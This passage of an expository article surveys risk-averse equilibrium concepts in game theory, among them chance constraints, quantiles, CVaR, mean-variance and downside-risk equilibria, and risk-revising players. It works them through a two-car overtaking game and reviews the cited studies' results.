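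In the two-car game, the effect of the target depends on which payoffs it separates. If the other car overtakes with probability $q$, the chances of reaching the target are:

| Target | Staying | Overtaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| above −50, up to 0 | 1 | $1-q$ | stay, if $q > 0$ |
| above 0, up to 5 | $1-q$ | $1-q$ | no difference |
| above 5, up to 20 | 0 | $1-q$ | overtake, if $q < 1$ |

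With a target of 10, overtaking is the better choice whenever the other car might stay. Both cars overtaking is now an equilibrium. Both drivers get −50 and miss the target, but neither has a reason to change, because staying would not bring 10 either. With a target of 0, staying always meets the target, while overtaking fails if the other car also overtakes. Both cars staying is then an equilibrium, which it was not for drivers who maximise expected payoff. With a target of 3, a driver succeeds exactly when the other car stays, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

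The same pattern of caution and recklessness appears with normally distributed payoffs. If a strategy's payoff has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the probability of reaching $t$ is $\Phi\big((m-t)/s\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Increasing $s$ lowers this probability if the mean is above the target and raises it if the mean is below. For example, a strategy with mean 4 reaches a target of 3 with probability 84% if its standard deviation is 1, and 69% if it is 2. For a target of 5, the probabilities are 16% and 31%.

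The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on where the target comes from. Achemine and Larbani (2022), in *Z-equilibrium in random bi-matrix games*, follow Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people look for a satisfactory option instead of the best one, and ask each player to name a satisfactory payoff. In their example, no average payoff is higher than 4. Two players who both want 10 reach it with probabilities of about 0 and 0.001, and Achemine and Larbani conclude that these players are too optimistic. When the targets drop to 3 and 2, both probabilities rise to 0.84. They suggest that players start from the highest average payoff and adjust the target until the probability suits them. But a player who does this is trading payoff against probability, which a step function with a fixed target does not describe.

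### Elections and other winner-take-all contests

Some contests have a real threshold. An ice hockey team that is one goal down in the last minutes often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the other team more likely to score again, but losing by two goals is usually no worse than losing by one.

Similarly, suppose one candidate in an election leads by 4 points on average, and each campaign can be cautious or bold. A cautious campaign adds a random swing with a standard deviation of 1 point to the lead, and a bold one adds a swing with a standard deviation of 4. The swings are normal, independent and zero on average. Candidates who maximise their expected vote are indifferent between the two. If they instead maximise their probability of winning, the leader does best by being cautious and the other candidate by being bold, whatever the opponent does. The leader then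 wins 83% of the time, compared with 99.8% if both are cautious.

The target here is the opponent's score rather than a fixed number. The score needed to win rises with the number of contestants. Each of ten equally good contestants has to beat the best of nine others, whose score will usually be well above average. All ten therefore have a reason to gamble, although they can't all improve their chances of winning. The step-shaped utility fits less well if there is a second prize or the margin matters, as it does for a party that wants seats as well as power.

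### Games with a confidence level

Confidence levels came into game theory from industrial planning. In the 1950s Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were scheduling heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but Charnes and colleagues (1972) recall that this gave it an implausible "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, yet some cold spells would need more oil than it could supply. The planners therefore used chance constraints, which required only that the plan satisfy certain conditions with at least a stated probability.

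Charnes, Kirby and Raike (1968) applied the method to games in *Zero-zero chance-constrained games*. Their companion paper, *Chance-Constrained Games with Partially Controllable Strategies* (1968), starts from a zero-sum payoff table and adds random disturbances with known distributions. Each player maximises the payoff they can secure with a given probability.

A game that is zero-sum in payoffs is generally not zero-sum in quantiles. Suppose that, whatever the players do, one pays the other a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With probability 0.95, the receiver gets at least −1.645. Also with probability 0.95, the payer pays at most 1.645. These two values are 3.29 apart, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. Cheng, Leung and Lisser (2016), in *Random-payoff two-person zero-sum game with joint chance constraints*, proved that the payer's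 value is an upper bound on the receiver's, and that the two are equal under certain assumptions. Račko (2021), in *Matrix games with random payoff*, explains that the bound applies when both confidence levels are above one half. For continuous payoffs, the assumptions for equality include that the two levels add up to 1. In the example, a receiver who requires a probability of 0.95 and a payer who requires only 0.05 both have a value of −1.645. Two levels above one half cannot add up to 1, and Račko suggests seeing players with such levels as playing different games.

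A player can solve the quantile problem by solving a series of target problems, as Cassidy, Field and Kirby (1972) do for zero-sum games in *Solution of a Satisficing Model for Random Payoff Games*. For any fixed payoff level, a linear program finds the strategy that guarantees the highest probability of reaching it, whatever the opponent does. That probability falls as the level rises, so the player can raise the level until the probability falls to $\beta$. Blau (1974), in *Random-Payoff Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the optimal values of two related models of this type correspond one-to-one under certain assumptions.

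All of these results are for two-player zero-sum games. In *Existence of Nash equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games* (2015; published in *Operations Research Letters* in 2016), Singh, Jouini and Lisser studied chance-constrained games with any number of players and knew of no earlier proof that such games have equilibria. Charnes and colleagues (1972) apply the quantile to the payoff of a single play, so the players' mixing is part of the risk. Singh and colleagues instead average the payoffs over everyone's mixed strategies and then take the quantile of that average, which is random only because of the environment. The payoffs in the two-car game are certain, so this quantile is the expected payoff, and $q$ stays at 3/13 for every confidence level.

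Averaging makes sense if a mixed strategy describes how a player divides resources, an interpretation that Račko mentions. An electricity company that sends 30% of its output to one market and 70% to another receives a weighted average of the two returns. But a driver who overtakes with probability 0.3 receives one payoff or the other, never their average.

In the simplest case, each player has one random payoff, and Singh and colleagues show that one can replace it with its quantile and solve an ordinary game. In the earlier example, overtaking a car that stays gives 30 on a dry road and 10 on a wet one, with equal chances. At any confidence level above 0.5 the quantile is 10, and the mixed-equilibrium probability of overtaking, $q$, satisfies $5(1-q) = 10(1-q) - 50q$, so $q = 1/11$, or about 0.09. At 0.5 or below the quantile is 30, and $q$ rises to 1/3.

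### Normally distributed payoffs

Now let every payoff be random. Player $i$'s payoff from the combination of actions $a$ is normal with mean $\mu_i(a)$ and variance $\sigma_i^2(a)$, and the payoffs are independent. Write $\eta(a)$ for the probability of $a$ under the players' mixed strategies. The averaged payoff is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean and variance

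$$m_i = \sum_a \eta(a)\,\mu_i(a), \qquad s_i^2 = \sum_a \eta(a)^2\,\sigma_i^2(a).$$

The weights in the variance are squared, as they are for a portfolio of independent investments, so spreading probability over more actions tends to reduce the risk. The averaged payoff reaches $u$ with probability at least $\beta$ if a standard normal variable falls below $(u - m_i)/s_i$ with probability at most $1-\beta$. This means that $(u - m_i)/s_i \le \Phi^{-1}(1-\beta)$, and the largest such $u$ is

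$$Q_\beta = m_i + s_i\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta).$$

At $\beta = 0.95$, the player maximises the mean payoff minus 1.645 standard deviations. At $\beta = 0.5$, the standard deviation term is zero, so the player maximises the expected payoff.

Singh and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if every player's confidence level is at least one half. The mean is linear in a player's own probabilities, and the standard deviation is convex in them, so a blend of two strategies has a standard deviation no higher than the weighted average of theirs. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1-\beta)$ is zero or negative at these confidence levels, the whole expression is concave, so a blend of two best responses is also a best response. Kakutani's theorem requires this convexity, and its other conditions follow from continuity.

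When the confidence level is below one half, the sign changes, so players like spread, the proof fails, and an equilibrium may not exist. In one example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Every payoff also includes independent normal noise with the same variance. If both confidence levels are below one half, each player's criterion is strictly convex in their own probabilities, so neither player mixes, but in every pure outcome one of them would rather switch. If the quantile instead applies to the payoff of a single play, the same game has an equilibrium at every confidence level strictly between 0 and 1. Two strategies that each reach $u$ with probability $\beta$ also do so when mixed, so mixtures of best responses are always best responses.

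Singh and colleagues extend their theorem to elliptical distributions, which include the normal distribution and allow correlated payoffs. In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained games* (2015), they prove that an equilibrium exists when players know only a set of possible payoff distributions and apply the chance constraint to the worst one.

### The tail and the penalty on diversification

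The worst outcomes fall below the quantile, and a player who maximises it ignores how bad they are. This problem does not show up when payoffs are normally distributed, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the whole distribution, including the tail.

In the two-car game, suppose each driver maximises the quantile of a single play's payoff at $\beta = 0.9$. If the other car overtakes 5% of the time, a driver who overtakes gets 20 in 95% of cases, so the quantile is 20. It would still be 20 if the loss from a collision were a million instead of 50.

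In another equilibrium, both cars overtake 30% of the time. Neither driver can secure 5 or 20, because the other car stays only 70% of the time. Both can secure 0 while overtaking 30% of the time, because the cars then collide in only 9% of cases, less than the 10% that the criterion excludes. The average payoff is 2.15, compared with 3.85 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A driver who considered overtaking as a separate action would reject it, since it leads to a collision 30% of the time, but mixing it with staying keeps the probability of a collision below the 10% threshold.

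The quantile can also be lower for a diversified investment than for a concentrated one. Suppose an investor can put money into two independent loans, each of which gains 5 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 with probability 0.04. At $\beta = 0.95$, putting everything into one loan has a quantile of 5, because the 4% chance of default is below the 5% that the quantile ignores. Splitting the money equally makes a loss of 100 far less likely, but the chance that at least one loan defaults is 7.8%, so the quantile falls to −47.5.

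This matters for the existence of equilibrium as well as for prudence. If a mixed strategy is a division of resources, the investor has two best responses, putting everything in one loan or everything in the other, and every division between them is worse. The condition on mixtures therefore fails at a confidence level far above one half, so the theorem for elliptical payoffs does not carry over to payoffs of this kind. Conditional value-at-risk, which averages the payoffs in the tail, accounts for the size of large losses and does not penalize diversification.

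## Replacing the mean with a risk measure

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average payoff over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. An investor who maximises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ splits the money between the two loans. With everything in one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it pays, so the average payoff over them is −79. For the split investment, the corresponding average is about −49, because the two loans seldom default together.

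Players could replace the mean with risk measures other than CVaR, and different measures can rank even simple gambles differently.

### Four measures of one gamble

Let $X$ pay 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its mean is 5, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 25. A mean-variance player maximises

$$E[X] - \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

where $\gamma \ge 0$ is the player's dislike of spread. The gamble is worth $5 - 25\gamma$ to this player.

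Variance counts the payoff of 10 as just as risky as the payoff of 0, since both are 5 away from the mean. A lower partial moment counts only shortfalls below a target $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{LPM}_{\tau,d}(X) = E\big[\max(0,\, \tau - X)^d\big].$$

A higher degree $d$ gives large shortfalls more weight relative to small ones. With $\tau = 5$ and $d = 2$, only the payoff of 0 contributes, and the moment is 12.5. If a player subtracts $\gamma$ times this moment from the mean, the gamble is worth $5 - 12.5\gamma$ to them.

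The CVaR is the average payoff over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For $\alpha \le 0.5$, these outcomes all have payoff 0, so the CVaR is 0. For larger $\alpha$, it is $10(\alpha - 0.5)/\alpha$, which is 3.75 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and reaches the mean at $\alpha = 1$.

The entropic risk measure is

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\,\log E\big[e^{-\theta X}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

At $\theta = 0.1$ the gamble is worth 3.80. The value approaches the mean as $\theta$ falls to 0 and the worst payoff as $\theta$ grows. Because the logarithm is increasing, a player who applies this measure to a whole gamble ranks gambles exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function $-e^{-\theta x}$ does. We can therefore find the equilibria for such players by replacing each payoff $x$ in the table with $-e^{-\theta x}$. In the two-car game with $\theta = 0.1$, the new table has a mixed Nash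 equilibrium in which each car overtakes with probability 0.003.

### What a sensible measure should satisfy

Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed a set of axioms for risk measures in 1999, with finance in mind. In terms of payoffs, where a higher value $\rho(X)$ is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $Y$ pays at least as much as $X$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Y) \ge \rho(X)$.
- Translation: adding a sure amount $c$ to every payoff adds $c$ to the value.
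- Concavity: $\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \ge \lambda \rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so diversification never makes things worse than the weighted average.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every payoff by $t > 0$ multiplies the value by $t$.

A measure that satisfies all four is coherent. A measure that satisfies the first three is a convex risk measure. (The name comes from the convention in finance of measuring losses, which turns the concavity inequality round.) The criteria so far compare as follows, with a fixed target for the lower partial moment:

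| Criterion | Monotone | Translation | Concave | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mean minus $\gamma$ × variance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mean minus $\gamma$ × lower partial moment | yes | no | yes | no |
| Entropic | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Mean minus variance violates monotonicity, the axiom that seems hardest to give up. The gamble $X$ never pays less than 0, yet a mean-variance player values it at $5 - 25\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is above 0.2, this value is negative, so the player prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10. Monotonicity also fails at lower $\gamma$. If the prize is $x$ instead of 10, the gamble is worth $x/2 - \gamma x^2/4$, which falls as $x$ rises above $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.15$, the player prefers a prize of 9 to a prize of 10.

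One fix is to subtract the average shortfall below the mean instead of the variance. Gangwani and Sinha list this measure, the mean-semideviation, as coherent when the weight on the shortfall is at most 1. Our gamble has an average shortfall of 2.5, so with such a weight its value is at least 2.5.

### Risk aversion as a worst-case mean

Every convex risk measure has a second form, in which the player computes an ordinary mean under a pessimistic distribution. With finitely many outcomes, the proof is short. Let $\rho$ be a convex risk measure on payoffs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$, and for any probability distribution $Q$ over the outcomes define the penalty

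$$c(Q) = \sup_Y \big\{\rho(Y) - E_Q[Y]\big\}.$$

The claim is that

$$\rho(X) = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[X] + c(Q)\big\}.$$

One direction follows from the definition. Since $c(Q)$ is at least $\rho(X) - E_Q[X]$, no distribution can make the right-hand side smaller than $\rho(X)$.

It remains to find a distribution that attains equality. Because $\rho$ is concave, a plane touches its graph at $X$ and lies nowhere below it. That is, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with

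$$\rho(Y) \le \rho(X) + \sum_k w_k (Y_k - X_k) \quad \text{for every } Y.$$

If one payoff $X_k$ rises slightly and the others stay fixed, the value cannot fall, by monotonicity, so $w_k$ cannot be negative. Adding a constant $c$ to every payoff changes the left side to $\rho(X) + c$, by the translation axiom, and the inequality can hold for both positive and negative $c$ only if the weights sum to 1. The weights are therefore a probability distribution $Q$. Rearranging the inequality shows that $\rho(Y) - E_Q[Y]$ is highest at $Y = X$, so $c(Q) = \rho(X) - E_Q[X]$, which is the equality we need.

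The proof also shows what is wrong with the mean-variance criterion. The criterion weights outcome $k$ by $p_k\big(1 - 2\gamma(X_k - E[X])\big)$, where $p_k$ is the true probability, and this weight is negative when the payoff $X_k$ is far enough above the mean.

For the entropic measure, the penalty is $1/\theta$ times the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to the true distribution, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the example with $\theta = 0.1$, the pessimistic distribution gives the payoff of 0 a probability of 0.73. The mean falls to 2.69, and adding the penalty of 1.11 gives 3.80, as before.

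If $\rho$ is also positively homogeneous, scaling $Y$ scales the expression inside the supremum, so the penalty can only be 0 or infinite. A coherent measure is therefore the lowest mean over a fixed set of distributions. A player who uses one thus seems to be unsure of the odds, which is the starting assumption in robust equilibria.

For CVaR one can find the set directly. To average over the worst fraction $\alpha$, take some probability $m_k \le p_k$ from each outcome until the total is $\alpha$, and choose the amounts that make the average as low as possible. Writing $q_k = m_k/\alpha$ gives

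$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\Big\{\sum_k q_k X_k \;:\; 0 \le q_k \le \frac{p_k}{\alpha},\ \sum_k q_k = 1\Big\}.$$

The pessimistic distribution can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it can raise a 2% probability to 20%.

### Two drivers who maximise CVaR

Suppose the other car overtakes with probability $q$, and a driver who overtakes with probability $p$ does not count own randomising as risk. The driver averages over $p$ first, which gives $5 + 15p$ if the other car stays and $-50p$ if it overtakes. The second figure is lower for every $p$, so the pessimistic distribution raises the probability that the other car overtakes as far as it can, from $q$ to $q/\alpha$ (or to 1, if $q$ exceeds $\alpha$). The driver maximises

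$$\Big(1 - \frac{q}{\alpha}\Big)(5 + 15p) - \frac{q}{\alpha}\,50p.$$

This is the expected payoff of a Nash player who believes that the other car overtakes with probability $q/\alpha$. A Nash player is indifferent at $3/13$, so the mixed equilibrium is

$$q = \frac{3\alpha}{13}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the drivers play a Nash equilibrium. As $\alpha$ falls to 0, they overtake less, and the equilibrium approaches the outcome in which both play their security strategy, which is to stay.

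The two pure equilibria remain equilibria at every level of $\alpha$. If the other car is certain to stay in lane, overtaking gives a certain payoff of 20, so risk aversion has no effect. But if the other car overtakes one time in a hundred, very cautious drivers, those with $\alpha$ below about 0.043, stay in lane, and all others overtake.

It may seem that cautious drivers pay for their caution with a lower average payoff. One driver alone would. But when both overtake with probability $q$, each receives on average

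$$5 + 10q - 65q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 1/13$. Nash drivers overtake three times as often as that, since neither takes into account what overtaking costs the other. Drivers with $\alpha = 1/3$ hit the maximum exactly and get 5.38 each, against 3.85 for Nash drivers. This comes from the payoffs of this game, in which the risky action also hurts the other player.

An equilibrium still exists here under CVaR. For any fixed action of the opponent, the driver's payoff, averaged over their own randomising, is linear in their own probabilities, and a concave measure of something linear is concave. Any mixture of best responses is therefore also a best response, as Kakutani's theorem requires. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (Liu, 2026) uses this argument for players who are uncertain about each other's private information, and assumes only that the risk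 measure is monotone and concave. The argument fails if players count their own randomising as risk.

Gangwani and Sinha study the difficulty of computing equilibria in games where the only risk comes from uncertain payoffs and players use CVaR or a similar measure. They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is in the complexity class PPAD, as is finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Exact equilibria are harder to compute because some two-player games with coherent measures have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, whereas a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium in rational probabilities.

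### Mean-variance equilibrium

Slumbers and colleagues apply the mean-variance criterion to the risk that comes from other players. Let $M$ be a player's payoff table, $\varsigma$ the opponent's mixed strategy and $\sigma$ the player's own. The best response solves

$$\max_\sigma\; \sigma^{T} M \varsigma - \gamma\, \sigma^{T} \Sigma\, \sigma \quad \text{subject to } \sigma(a) \ge \varepsilon \text{ for every action } a,\quad \sum_a \sigma(a) = 1.$$

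The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the covariances between the payoffs of the player's actions as the opponent's action varies:

$$\Sigma_{jk} = \sum_i \varsigma(a_i)\,\big(u(a_j, a_i) - \bar u_j\big)\big(u(a_k, a_i) - \bar u_k\big),$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the expected payoff of action $a_j$. The program has the form of Harry Markowitz's portfolio problem, with actions in place of assets and probabilities in place of shares of wealth. The term $\sigma^T \Sigma \sigma$ is the variance that remains after the player has averaged over own randomising. In a mean-variance equilibrium each player's strategy solves this program, given the other's.

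The floor $\varepsilon$ makes every player take every action now and then. Slumbers and colleagues include it to mimic mistakes, so that a player can never be sure the other car will stay.

Slumbers and colleagues prove two results about the program. First, for a fixed strategy of the opponent and any desired expected payoff, some value of $\gamma$ gives a best response that reaches this payoff with the least possible variance. Second, every finite game has a mean-variance equilibrium. The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem again. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning $\sigma^T \Sigma \sigma$ is never negative, so the objective is concave and the best responses form a convex set. They contrast the existence result with earlier work by Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou, who also put variance into the players' criterion and found that almost none of the resulting games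 had a mixed equilibrium.

In the two-car game, the driver's averaged payoff differs by $5 + 65p$ between the two actions of the other car, so its variance is $q(1-q)(5+65p)^2$. The driver maximises

$$5(1-q) + p\,(15 - 65q) - \gamma\, q(1-q)(5 + 65p)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero, and then $p = q$ because the drivers are alike, gives

$$\frac{3}{13} - q = 10\gamma\, q(1-q)(1 + 13q).$$

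With $\gamma = 0.1$ the solution is $q \approx 0.08$, as long as $\varepsilon < q$. Unlike a player who mixes in a Nash equilibrium, the driver is not indifferent between the two actions. Staying is worth 4.4 and overtaking −21.7, but overtaking 8% of the time is worth 4.6.

| Criterion | $q$ | Average payoff | Both overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 0.231 | 3.85 | 5.3% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.115 | 5.29 | 1.3% |
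| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.023 | 5.20 | 0.05% |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.080 | 5.38 | 0.6% |

The mean-variance result depends on the units of the payoffs, so a value of $\gamma$ is meaningful only relative to their scale. Recording all the payoffs in units a tenth of the size turns 20 into 200 and −50 into −500, and $\gamma = 0.1$ then gives $q \approx 0.018$. The CVaR results stay the same because CVaR is positively homogeneous.

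Slumbers and colleagues argue against expected utility by saying that a "0.01%" chance of the other car overtaking changes a driver's expected payoff by only 0.5, while the variance term is $47.6\gamma$. Both figures are for a 1% chance, the value of $\varepsilon$ in their worked example. In that example, they compare a driver who stays 99% of the time with one who overtakes 99% of the time, and find the cautious strategy better once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.32. But neither strategy is the best response at $\gamma = 0.32$. The program's solution there is to overtake about 46% of the time, and the driver overtakes as rarely as the floor allows only once $\gamma$ is close to 2.

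### Matrix games, a stag hunt and a road

To compute equilibria, Slumbers and colleagues use stochastic fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the other's past strategies. It converges in some classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, but not in all. If the strategies converge, they converge to a mean-variance equilibrium.

For games too large for a table, Slumbers and colleagues adapt a method called policy-space response oracles. It keeps a small collection of policies, each a rule that maps situations to moves. In every round it computes an equilibrium among these policies, trains a new policy by reinforcement learning as a best response to that equilibrium, and adds it to the collection. The adapted version uses the mean-variance criterion both to compute the equilibrium and to train the best response. The baselines use Nash equilibrium,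 quantal response equilibrium (whose players choose better actions more often but not always) and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium (a version of Nash equilibrium that allows for small mistakes), among others.

The matrix games were random coordination games with 100 or 500 actions. About a tenth of the actions gave high payoffs if both players chose them, but a player could lose up to 10 if they did not. The other actions had lower payoffs, but never below 0. The baselines reached expected payoffs similar to those of the mean-variance players, with higher variance. This is close to what the definition implies, since only the mean-variance players were trying to reduce variance.

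The stag hunt took place on a grid of five by five squares with two players, two plants and a stag that moved towards the nearest player. Gathering a plant paid 2. Catching the stag together paid each player 5, and meeting it alone cost 2. Mean-variance players, with $\gamma = 0.15$, settled on plants:

| | Stags caught | Caught by the stag | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
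| Mean-variance | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

When paired with their own kind, the mean-variance players met the stag alone about as often as the Nash players did, although Slumbers and colleagues describe the plant-gathering outcome as the safe one. Weighting the outcomes by their rewards gives the mean-variance players less than a quarter of the Nash players' total. They were safer when the two populations met. Over 1,000 test episodes, the Nash players kept hunting a stag that their partners ignored, and it caught them many times, while the mean-variance players went on gathering plants. Caution thus greatly reduces rewards among players who can expect to coordinate, but protects players from others whose plans they do not know.

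The driving experiment turned the two-car game into a simulation. Two cars approached each other on a two-way road with three slow vehicles ahead of each. Arriving paid 2, a crash cost 2, driving at a good speed earned 0.2 and coming very close to another car cost 0.1. Slumbers and colleagues trained each method five times, with $\gamma = 0.5$ for the mean-variance cars, and tested it on 50 episodes:

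| | Crashes | Arrivals | Average reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.97 | −4.80 |
| Nash | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.85 | −4.84 |
| Quantal response | 43.0 | 7.0 | 1.60 | −2.84 |
| Mean-variance | 5.5 | 46.0 | 4.36 | 0.10 |

Self-play, in which a policy trains only against its latest version, had the fewest crashes of any baseline, and Slumbers and colleagues report that their method crashed seven times less often than self-play. The mean-variance figures add up to 51.5 for 50 episodes, so at least one of them must be slightly off. The mean-variance cars waited for the oncoming lane to clear before overtaking, whereas the Nash cars pulled out at once and nearly always crashed.

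The gap in crashes is too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to attribute all of it to the equilibrium concept. The Nash cars were trying to maximise average reward, yet they earned far less of it than the mean-variance cars. Some of this could be the effect seen in the two-car table, where cautious drivers do better together. But a car that crashes in four episodes out of five could probably have earned more by waiting, which suggests that training had not found an equilibrium. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that two of their other baselines, quantal response and trembling-hand, are likely only approximations in these large games. They also did not compare their cars with risk-averse learning methods outside this family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mean-variance equilibrium from that of penalising variance in training.

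### Counting only the downside

Penalising variance also penalises good surprises, which can produce odd equilibria in games. If the payoff for overtaking alone rises from 20 to 100, mean-variance drivers with $\gamma = 0.1$ overtake 12.8% of the time instead of 8%, as one would expect. But if it rises to 1,000, they overtake only 6.5% of the time, because a payoff that large adds more to the variance penalty than to the mean.

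Slumbers and colleagues had acknowledged that penalising upside variance was a limitation of their method. Slumbers, Evans and colleagues (2024) set out to remove it in *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*. They also object that the mean and variance ignore the finer shape of the payoff distribution, and that the earlier model included risk from opponents but not from the environment. In their downside risk-aware equilibrium, players maximise expected payoff minus $\gamma$ times a penalty built from lower partial moments, with the expectation taken over the opponent's actions and random states of the world.

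For the two-car game, take a target of 0 and degree 2. Staying never pays less than 0. A driver who overtakes with probability $p$ falls short only if the other car overtakes too, by $50p$ on average, so the lower partial moment is $2500\,q p^2$. (The published formula also divides by the number of actions, which amounts to using a smaller $\gamma$.) The equilibrium condition is

$$15 - 65q = 5000\gamma\, q^2,$$

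and at $\gamma = 0.1$ the solution is $q = 0.12$, compared with 0.08 under variance. When the prize for overtaking alone goes up to 1,000, $q$ rises to 0.71.

In larger games the penalty is harder to write down. The method needs a matrix like $\Sigma$, and Slumbers, Evans and colleagues define its entry for actions $i$ and $j$ by multiplying a power of the shortfall of $i$ by the distance of $j$ from the target. This matrix is generally not symmetric, so they make it symmetric by one of three methods and, if necessary, replace it with the nearest matrix for which the program is concave. The existence proof and the guarantee of least downside risk apply to this adjusted penalty. In the two-car game the penalty equals the lower partial moment of the averaged payoff, but in general it only approximates it, because it is computed from each action's shortfall separately.

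They tested the idea on three games: a synthetic game with 100 actions, some with highly skewed payoffs; a market in which two investors divide their wealth among ten assets; and a contest between firms choosing which products to sell. For each game they compared the downside risk of the downside method and the mean-variance method across the range of expected payoffs that both reached. Relative to a mean-variance result of 1, the downside method's risk was 0.2 in the synthetic game, 0.23 in the asset market and 0.93 in the product game.

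The comparison again uses a measure that only one side was minimising. The more telling result is that as $\gamma$ rose, the mean-variance players' variance fell, as it should, but their downside risk went up in the synthetic game and the asset market. They had moved to portfolios with steady returns that were mostly below the target. In the product game, the downside measure reached 21,396 at the highest $\gamma$, even though the variance had dropped substantially.

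The results depend on the target $\tau$. In the asset market it was the expected return of a portfolio picked at random. In the synthetic game, where Slumbers, Evans and colleagues varied it, a higher target made players give up more expected payoff as $\gamma$ rose. For a fixed target, the mean minus a lower partial moment is also the expected value of an ordinary concave utility function, $x - \gamma\max(0, \tau - x)^d$. If players applied this function to each single payoff, Nash's theory would still apply, with the transformed payoffs in the table. In the two-car game with the same numbers, −50 becomes −300 and $q = 1/21$, about 0.05. The downside-averse drivers' value is 0.12 instead only because they average over their own randomising before they measure shortfalls.

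### Judging risk before or after private information

All these players assess risk once, but people often learn something between planning and acting. A company that programs a fleet of cars judges the risk of a policy before anyone knows which passengers will be in a hurry, while a driver judges it on the day. The timing makes no difference to players who maximise expected payoff, because a plan that is best on average is also best given any information that has a positive probability. Other risk measures generally lack this property. Liu cites an earlier result that, without special constructions, only the mean and the worst case always give consistent judgements.

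In Liu's example, two players each have a private type, G or H, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each player chooses S or D and tries to keep losses low, judging a plan by the average loss over the worst two thirds of cases. Suppose the other player chooses D as type G and S as type H. The first player's losses are then:

| Own type and action | Other is G | Other is H | Worst two thirds |
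|---|---|---|---|
| G, S | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| G, D | 59 | 11 | 47 |
| H, S | 59 | 7 | 46 |
| H, D | 60 | 0 | 45 |

Before learning their type, the player compares four plans. The best is "D as G, S as H", with a risk of 47, and since the game is symmetric, it is an equilibrium for both players to follow this plan. Once the player learns their type, the last column applies, and type G prefers S while type H prefers D. Together these choices make up the plan "S as G, D as H", which had the highest risk of the four beforehand, at 49.

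The reversal happens because the worst two thirds of all cases are not the worst two thirds for each type. Under the original plan, type G loses 59 or 11 and type H loses 59 or 7. The worst two thirds of all cases include every loss of 59, most of the losses of 11 and none of the losses of 7, so they cover five sixths of type G's cases but only half of type H's. When each type instead averages over its own worst two thirds, type G is more cautious than the original judgement implied and type H is less cautious.

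Liu's risk-revising players correct for this. When they learn their type, they adjust their level of caution to match the share of that type's cases that counted in the original assessment. Type G averages over the worst five sixths and finds D better, 39.8 against 42.4. Type H averages over the worst half and finds S better, 59 against 60, so the plan is an equilibrium again. Liu proves that when players revise this way, starting from the plan they are following, any equilibrium after the revision was also an equilibrium before it. The converse needs a further condition on how rankings carry over from one revision to another.

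The drawback of consistency is that a player of type H must base their caution on losses that would have occurred only if they had been type G. The revision also depends on which plan the players start from. Liu gives an example based on a different pair of strategies, where type G averages over the worst half and type H over the worst five sixths. Type G then chooses S, type H chooses D, and the original plan fails.

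## Aversion to one's own randomising and the existence of equilibrium

The risk-averse drivers in the two-car game disliked the risk from the other car but not the risk from their own randomising. If players instead treat both risks the same way, some games have no equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to these games because a mixture of two best responses may not itself be a best response.

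### A game without an equilibrium

Two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wants to match and cares much more about matching on heads than on tails. The column player wants to mismatch.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let $r$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose heads. If both maximise expected payoff, the only equilibrium has $r = 1/2$, which makes the column player indifferent, and $c = 1/10$, which makes the row player indifferent.

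Now let the row player maximise the mean minus $\gamma$ times the variance of the final payoff, counting all chance. Heads has mean $9c$ and variance $81c(1-c)$, and tails has mean $1-c$ and variance $c(1-c)$. If we write $m_H, m_T$ for the means and $v_H, v_T$ for the variances, the mixture has variance

$$r\,v_H + (1-r)\,v_T + r(1-r)(m_H - m_T)^2.$$

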